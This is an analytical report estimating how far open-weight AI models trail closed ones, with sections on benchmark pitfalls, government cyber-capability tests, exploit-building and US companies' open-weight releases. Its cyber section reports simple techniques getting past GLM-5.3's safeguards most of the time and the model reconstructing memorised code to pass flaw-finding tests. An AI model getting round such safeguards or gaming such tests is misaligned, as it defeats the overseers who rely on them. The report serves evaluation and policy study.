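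The table also doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on public tests. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, and V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 44% on PortBench, which is private. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%. Either OpenAI also trained its small model towards the public test, or PortBench is harder in a way that hurts weaker models most. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Training on tests probably explains some of the difference between two months and eight, but saturated public benchmarks would produce much of the same pattern.

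In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61% on PortBench, which is oddly almost the same as the older Opus 4.6. Outsiders also can't check PortBench's tasks, because CAISI has to keep them secret for the test to work.

The statistics are also open to question. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models, far fewer than the students who sit a typical school exam. The formula also assumes that a more capable model is more likely to succeed at every task, but V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks and lost clearly on three. A single capability score averages out these differences, and the margin of 28 points does not reflect them.

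The July assessment is some evidence against a fixed bias. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of around six months. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But CAISI had changed its test suite since assessing V4 Pro, dropping ARC-AGI-2, one of that model's weak points, and adding a second hacking test. The fall in the lag from eight months to six may therefore not be real progress.

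### Errors that make the lag look longer

Sending private benchmark questions to a Chinese developer's own service could expose them, so testers often rent the model from another hosting company that promises not to keep any data. METR does this, as do Epoch AI for FrontierMath and Ihle for WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning problems. Hosting companies sometimes set up an open-weight model incorrectly or run a compressed version, and the model then performs slightly worse than it should. The loss is hard to detect and mainly affects open-weight models in private tests, so it could account for part of the difference between private and public results.

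Poor hosting does not explain CAISI's result. The centre ran V4 Pro on rented hardware under its own control, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That check would catch a badly broken installation, but because GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, it could have missed a fault that appears only in long, multi-step tasks.

A model's score also depends on the prompt and software used to test it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower. For longer tasks, CAISI gave every model the same general-purpose software and a fixed limit on how much text it could read and write. This treats models equally, but it may understate the ability of a model that works best with its developer's own tools or needs more text to reach an answer. CAISI acknowledges that its scores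 on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably for reasons like these. Closed models face the same conditions, so the effect on the lag could go either way, but a tester who has not tuned the setup for an unfamiliar open-weight model will more often underrate it.

Some "private" tests are also less private for closed developers. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI-2 requires sending its semi-private questions through their developers' services. If this exposure raised closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds too early, which makes the measured lag too long. PortBench is safer because it is newer and CAISI built it, but its tasks have also passed through closed companies' services, while the open-weight models ran on CAISI's machines.

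Luck adds a smaller error. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to score a little above its true level. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck.

Allowing for these errors, six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in broad capability for the first half of 2026. Public benchmarks probably understate the lag at four to six months, and private ones probably overstate it at eight to ten. Other tests that models are less likely to have been trained on give similar results. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on its furniture-assembly test in September, and the British government's hacking tests, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 465*, gave four to seven months.

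The lag may be longer on real work than any of these estimates. Developers train on the kinds of tasks that are easy to turn into tests, even when they have never seen a particular test. The large closed companies also have more paying customers, whose feedback covers everything else.

### Each benchmark belongs to an era

Outdated tests can also mislead. SemiAnalysis argues that people design a benchmark to distinguish between current models, developers then train until their models score near the maximum, and everyone moves on to another benchmark.

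SemiAnalysis counts three eras so far. In the first, from 2022 to 2024, the tests were short questions and small programming problems. The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024 and brought harder mathematics and expert-level questions. The agentic era began in 2025, and its tests involve long tasks such as repairing software and searching the web. Within each era, SemiAnalysis scales the scores on each benchmark so that the best is 100, then averages them. It then measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

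In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up. DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind in January 2025, and an updated version closed the gap in May. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. SemiAnalysis concludes that catch-up time halves with each era.

That conclusion depends heavily on two choices. The first is which open-weight model counts as having matched o1-preview. On the ECI and several of Ihle's thresholds, the original R1 did so in January 2025, after 4.3 months. By that count, open-weight models caught up slightly faster in the reasoning era than in the agentic one. The second is which model opens the agentic era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open-weight models needed six months to pass it. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, or by about 30% rather than half.

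Different assessments of R1 also explain why SemiAnalysis finds the lag shrinking while the 17-benchmark analysis finds it growing since January 2025. If R1 caught up with o1-preview, the lag was unusually small in early 2025 and has grown since. If it didn't, the lag kept shrinking into 2026.

The more useful part of the argument is that the gap reopens when a closed developer finds a new way to make models useful, because the others need time to work out how it did so. Meanwhile, the standard benchmarks still measure the old skills, on which open-weight models have nearly caught up. Lambert estimates that benchmarks shift focus every 12 to 18 months, and expects the next shift to be towards specialised work such as law, accounting and healthcare. He expects open-weight models to struggle there because the training data are more private than computer code, though he notes that there is very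 little evidence so far. Even the current tests miss something, since SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work although Kimi K3 scored higher on some of the firm's calculations.

### Models that developers have not released

All these estimates count from the day the public could first use a closed model, but its developer had it earlier. The internal frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached, including in unreleased models, so it is always at or above the public frontier.

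According to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it planned to keep that model back for months. An earlier model, GPT-4, came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to SemiAnalysis.

Anthropic staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes. On 7 April the company announced the model in its *System Card* (2026), which calls it Anthropic's most capable model to date, but gave only a small group of partners access. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, explains that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare for the model's hacking ability. The public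 got its first model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), 105 days after staff first had access to Mythos Preview.

Even then, the public version was limited. Anthropic released the new model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and it is available only to trusted partners.

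An unreleased model affects the backward-looking lag only once an open-weight model catches up with it. scaling01 left Mythos Preview out of the calculation for Kimi K3 and got the same answer, because K3 was far below its level. On Raschka's figures, no closed model released before September 2026 scored as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on that index by the time its weights came out on 4 November. That was 148 days after Fable 5's public release, but 253 days after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, a model about as capable as Fable 5.

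The extra 105 days should not go into every estimate. Anthropic delayed Fable 5 for an unusually long time because it was worried about the model's hacking ability, and a company's strongest unreleased model is not always far ahead of what its competitors sell. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, nearly 20 points above Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.5, which was already public, scored 78%.

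Open-weight developers also have models internally before they release them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot's API 12 days before its weights came out, and Moonshot's staff must have had it for longer. To compare the technical progress of two companies, an analyst should measure the time between their internal models, leaving out the open-weight developer's own delay before release. To measure how long a capability exists before anyone can download it, the analyst should include that delay and count from the closed developer's first internal use to the release of the open weights.

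## Measuring the lag in one dangerous capability: hacking

A general index averages many skills, so it can give the wrong lag for any one of them. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind on hacking, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6.

A single skill can also improve much faster than a model's general ability. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. According to the new model's card, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, from the first and largest stage of training, and all the gains came from later training. On tests of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. Z.ai says this ability developed faster than it expected.

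Governments measure hacking separately because a capable model can help criminals as much as defenders. They can also run tests that most outsiders cannot. When AISI and CAISI test closed models, the companies switch off the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public versions, so the scores reflect what the models can do.

### AISI's two tests

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test.

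The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

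The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps the model completed.

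| Open-weight model | Level on narrow tasks | Lag | Level on the range | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

These data set no upper limit on V4 Pro's lag on the range. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4 Pro and was not among the best closed models at hacking even at release, so another closed model had probably passed V4 Pro's level before that.

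In earlier internal tests, AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months. The new range of 4 to 7 months is shorter, but a rough calculation suggests that the gap in ability did not shrink, because the best models were improving faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that their hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At the slower pace, a lag of 6 to 10 months puts closed models ahead by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, while at the faster pace, a lag of 4 to 7 months puts them ahead by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8.

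The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI rented the open-weight models from other hosts, so it may have paid different prices.

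The range is easier than a real network because it has no human defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and treats the range results as the weaker evidence. It also says the study cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

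### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model that AISI and CAISI tested together. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model is told about a flaw and has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's separate report on GLM-5.2 lists scores of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

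These scores include credit for partial progress, which makes K3 look closer to the leaders than it was. The most serious result on ExploitBench is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models built such an exploit for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 built none.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

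The assessment gives no lag in months, but the dates allow an estimate. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete this range. Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July, so an open-weight model completed it within four months. That probably overstates K3's ability, because it succeeded in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Its average of 17 steps is better evidence.

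The agencies updated the assessment on 12 August and still called it preliminary. They had run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is one reason for K3's weak results.

### GLM-5.3 and Epoch's cyber index

K3 led the open-weight models at hacking only briefly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

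Epoch AI has a version of its capability index that covers only cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on it in October 2026, with 160 points. That is above GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both released in April. The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had 171. Barry puts the lag at 6-7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

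The lag of six to seven months is counted to October, almost two months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. On the release day, GPT-5.4, the last frontier model that GLM-5.3 beat, was almost six months old, and GPT-5.5, the first public model to score higher, was about four months old. GLM-5.3's lag at release was therefore four to six months, close to AISI's results for the narrow tasks.

Epoch warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests, and the choice of tests matters even within hacking. In CAISI's July results, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, but on a set of hacking puzzles GPT-5.5 led with 71% to Mythos Preview's 66%. A gap of two or three index points between models like these could disappear if Epoch added another benchmark.

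Another problem is that models can score well by remembering code. The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had deliberately put into open-source programs. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model had seen much of the original code in training, and code it reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this inflates scores on both sides and its effect on the lag is unclear.

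### Why the lag is longer on long attacks

GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and almost 7 on the range. An obvious explanation is that small differences in per-step success compound over many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time has a 52% chance of completing 32 steps in a row, while one that succeeds 95% of the time has a 19% chance.

That explains why scores are further apart on long attacks, but not why the lag is longer. If only reliability per step mattered, an older closed model as reliable as GLM-5.2 would match it on both the narrow tasks and the range, and both tests would give the same lag. For the lag to differ, GLM-5.2 must be worse at something that long attacks need more of, such as keeping to a plan, recovering from mistakes or handling a long record of earlier work. Lambert's observation that Chinese models handle long inputs less well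 fits this. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because the next step was too difficult or because it lost track of what it was doing.

The difference could also be partly due to chance. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out less than three months apart, and the gap between those two releases accounts for the whole difference between AISI's two lags for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. If it had completed a few more steps, AISI might have reported a lag of four months on both tests.

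Irregular used different scenarios and also found a longer lag on long attacks than the narrow tests show, which makes chance a less likely explanation. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The lag may be shorter than that, since GLM-5.3 could be closer in ability to a later closed model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

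### Do the tests underrate open-weight models?

AISI did not tune its software for the open-weight models and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. The token limit could also stop a wordy model before it reaches the later steps.

On the narrow tasks, the token limit made little difference. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. On the range, GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens on average to reach step 7 than any other model, so it was not wasting them. But both it and K3 may still have run out of tokens on later steps. The objection is therefore stronger for the range, where AISI's evidence is already weaker.

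A token limit is also a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because attackers pay in money. One run with Opus costs $85, which would pay for almost two runs with GLM-5.2 or about 70 with V4 Pro. Extra runs help little if the model always gets stuck at the same point, but they help a lot if it sometimes succeeds. With a 10% chance per run, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success, though on a real network the failures might alert somebody. Equal token limits are fair for judging technical progress, but they understate how useful a cheap open-weight model would be to an attacker.

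### Preparation time and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI calls the lag in hacking preparation time. Defenders with access to closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before the same hacking capability becomes available without the same safeguards.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, is the clearest test of the idea. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's last public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, while Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands and write exploits for them. Defenders with early access through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

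GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as Mythos Preview. Digital Today reported that in AISI's tests it solved 71.4% of the hardest narrow tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public that same month, but this did not end the preparation time, because OpenAI could still monitor the model's use and block dangerous requests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics used such test results to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated.

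GLM-5.3 largely caught up with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic in September, reports that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells closed models and had justified withholding Mythos Preview by predicting that others would catch up.

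The scores mostly support this claim. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), compared with the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in its own setup. On Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was five points behind Mythos Preview in October. GLM-5.3 has nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it may still be well behind at other kinds of hacking, and none of these results shows that it is as good at long attacks on whole networks.

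For building exploits, the preparation time was a little under five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the end of August. Anthropic's staff had the model from 24 February, so they had six months. Defenders outside Project Glasswing had less time, because they first got a comparable model when GPT-5.5 came out in late April.

AISI's published lags would have predicted the date of the match fairly well. Adding the July study's lag of 4 to 7 months to the announcement date gives August to November 2026, and GLM-5.3 arrived near the start of that period. The 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months gives October 2026 to February 2027, which is too late.

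It is harder to say whether the preparation was enough. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Then, in October, there was a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, along with several reported break-ins. Lambert still largely holds his view but says he is nervous about it, and he now expects an expensive period of adjustment for the software industry.

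His original evidence does not really test the claim about April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using stronger models for months and had fixed many of the flaws an attacker might have found. A quiet September could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the preparation worked. The October disclosures also do not show that open-weight models caused harm. Defenders may have found many of the disclosed flaws, and they can use GLM-5.3 too.

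Even after a flaw is found and fixed, users remain exposed until they install the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six recent releases of Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. Five months of preparation time is therefore worth less to organisations that are slow to update their software.

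### The new mark set by GPT-6 Astra

While open-weight models were catching up with Mythos Preview, closed models kept improving. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network whose designers planted an attack route. Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to find one that nobody intended.

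*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to last much longer than it did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

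As in the earlier tests, AISI tested with the safeguards off, so the public could not get these results from OpenAI's service. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models but plans to test other companies' models. Among the models whose results AISI has published, the best open-weight result on the easier range is still K3's single success in ten runs. The release of GPT-6 Astra began a new period for defenders to prepare, which will end when somebody releases an open-weight model that can do the same.

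## Checking who still releases strong weights: Meta and other US companies

A company that can build such a model must also choose to publish it. If every strong developer kept its weights private, the lag would keep growing. This is a real possibility. Meta, once the leading publisher of open weights, published no new language model for 16 months after releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

Three questions help to judge any release:

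- Is it the company's flagship? If the company sells something better, its open weights trail its own service as well as the frontier.
- How old is it? If the company sold the model before publishing the weights, the time between the two dates adds directly to the lag.
- What does the licence forbid? The terms affect which companies will host the model or build on it.

### Meta from Llama to Muse

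In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, its best model at the time, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published a letter arguing for open release. He reasoned in part that Meta lost little by giving its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. He also expected Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" starting in 2025, according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

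Llama 4 did not achieve that. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to the Llama family from users and in independent rankings. Critics also accused Meta of manipulating Llama 4's test results, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Meta executive denying that the company had trained on test questions. Zuckerberg then spent billions of dollars on a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang.

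His public position also changed that summer. In a 2025 letter about superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), he wrote that he still wanted to share the benefits widely, but that new safety concerns would require Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without the weights. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), gives no reason but says the company hopes to open-source future versions. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark fell short in coding and in long tasks with software tools, so Meta had little lead over its rivals to protect.

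Safety is a more plausible reason. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* relies partly on "deployment safeguards" to reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and Meta can enforce those only on its own servers. But Meta's commercial position had changed too. It was offering selected partners paid-style API access to Muse Spark, and in August it launched a coding tool, Muse Code. Once a company sells access to its models, free copies can take away customers, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument applied less well than before.

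Meta began publishing weights again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models and then compressed it to under 20 gigabytes. It runs on a personal computer with one ordinary graphics card.

Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* the same day. He argued that AI is safest when many people and companies have it, because they can keep one another in check, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading developers to keep powerful models to themselves. On releases, he promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He also announced that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them.

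On 2 September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model at the time. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not decided whether to publish the model's weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Meta announced a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, a few days before it published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

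### Muse Spark Open

When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, it already had two better models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Meta's engineers confirm in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that Muse Spark Open is the August version of Muse Spark with additional safety training, meant to make it harder to misuse when it runs without the filters on Meta's own service.

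The model scored only one point below version 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged it because it scored lower than version 1.3, but Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks 1.2 is the right comparison. Versions 1.2 and 1.3 share a base model, so 1.3's advantage comes from later training. Outsiders with enough data and computing power might be able to reproduce some of that advantage.

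Meta launched version 1.2 in early August, about ten weeks before it published the weights. The model's total lag is that delay plus how far it trailed the closed frontier at launch. Moonshot, by contrast, sold Kimi K3.1 Pro for only 12 days before publishing the weights.

The second part seems to have been larger for Muse Spark Open, at least in programming. In Amazon (2026), the model scored 56.6% on DeepSWE, a public software benchmark, compared with 69.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 nearly six months before Meta released Muse Spark Open's weights, so the ten-week delay explains less than half of the lag on that test. Amazon was promoting a competing model, but its table also includes a result that favors Meta. On AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of professional work, Muse Spark Open scored 49.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 47.3.

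Meta's own table shows Chinese open-weight models ahead of its Muse Spark Open in programming. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind Kimi K3 at 85 and also behind GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Muse Spark Open had the highest score of the models Meta listed, 89.2, on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which software tools a task requires.

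Lambert places the model above GLM-5.2 overall but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both of which had been out for weeks. He estimates that it roughly halved the gap between the best American and the best Chinese open-weight models. It did not shorten the worldwide lag, because better Chinese models were already available to download.

American releases make the size of the lag less dependent on Chinese companies. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model was 91 days behind the closed frontier on 1 December, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind. Without Chinese weights, the lag that day would have almost doubled but stayed under six months.

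Muse Spark Open needs less memory than its strongest Chinese rivals. It can run on two Mac Studio computers, which don't have enough memory for Kimi K3. A small firm or a determined hobbyist could afford the two computers, but most users will rent the model from a hosting company.

Meta's licence is aimed mainly at those hosting companies. They need a separate agreement with Meta if their revenue exceeds $20 million. Riley says this limit applies to revenue over 12 months, while Lambert says it applies to monthly revenue, which would exempt many more firms. Developers who build the model into their own software pay nothing, but they must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. The licence bars military use and use in critical infrastructure.

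Lambert is more concerned about a less visible condition, which extends the terms to the model's outputs and any models derived from it. This makes it unclear whether a company may safely use the outputs as training data, which could discourage other American developers from using Muse Spark Open to improve their own open-weight models. But he expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

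### OpenAI, Google and Amazon

Meta's choices look less unusual beside those of other American companies:

| Release | The company's best model? | Delay before the weights came out | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Yes | None | Meta's own |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | No | None | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | No | None | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | No | About ten weeks | Meta's own |
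| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Apparently | None | Amazon's own |

Apache 2.0, like the MIT licence, allows almost any use. The companies in this small group used it for models well below their best and wrote their own terms for the stronger ones. They presumably care more about controlling a model when other firms could make a lot of money from it.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay for GPT-5, so the free models put little of the company's revenue at risk. They also let OpenAI serve organisations that cannot send their data to an outside service, such as some hospitals and government offices. Without gpt-oss, many of these organisations would have chosen a Chinese or Meta model.

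Google similarly keeps Gemini closed and releases the weights of the much smaller Gemma. Gemma 4 has a version with 31 billion weights, about the size of Muse Glimmer. In Meta's own tests, Glimmer beat both this version and a Qwen model of similar size on about half of two dozen benchmarks. Unlike Gemini, Gemma is small enough to run on a user's own machine, so it brings Google users and developers whom Gemini would miss. Gemma is so far below Gemini in capability that it has little effect on the lag.

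European law also makes small open models more attractive to release. The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, but Constantin points out that the exemption does not cover models the law classes as posing systemic risk, a group that tends to include frontier models.

Amazon, by contrast, does not seem to be holding back a better model of its own than Ergo. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion at a time. It is the first model from a research team that Amazon set up 11 months earlier, and the company's previous Nova models were closed, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. Amazon released the weights the day it announced the model.

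Ergo's standing depends on which tests one trusts. It scored 65.4% on software tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and kept out of the training data, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 58.6% but far behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3%. Kimi, however, beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in the same table. Amazon considers its private tasks the most objective measure, but it chose them from the kind of work it designed Ergo to do, so they could favor Ergo even if it never saw them in training.

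Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because it earns money from renting out computers, whichever model its customers run. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service runs Ergo at more than 400 tokens per second, and that a faster mode, still in limited preview, reaches 2,200 on Amazon's newest chips. Customers can take the weights elsewhere, but they would give up that speed, so a popular open-weight model helps promote Amazon's chips.

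Amazon was also responding to customers who had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*. Lambert observes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese models come out first. An American company can therefore attract many users with a model that is not the best available, so it has less commercial reason to publish a stronger one.

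Smaller American developers also publish weights, including Reflection (Beam) and Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling). In Amazon's December table, Inkling 2 Small beat Muse Spark Open on all seven coding benchmarks. Meta had the best American open-weight model for less than seven weeks before Ergo overtook it, so the supply of American weights no longer depends on Meta alone.

### Has Meta returned to openness?

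Many observers thought Meta had returned to open weights. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) described the August announcements as a return to the strategy that had once set Meta apart. Lambert greeted Muse Spark Open with "US open weights are back!" Meta did what it had said it would. In April it hoped to open later versions of Muse Spark, and in August it promised to release the weights of version 1.2 within weeks. They took nine weeks to arrive, but the released model was large and useful, and the version it came from was still recent.

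The other reading is that Meta now releases weights only for models that are no longer its best. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports Wang's statement that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The releases are consistent with this, since Meta had already moved on to version 1.3 and announced Muse Wonder when it released the weights for version 1.2.

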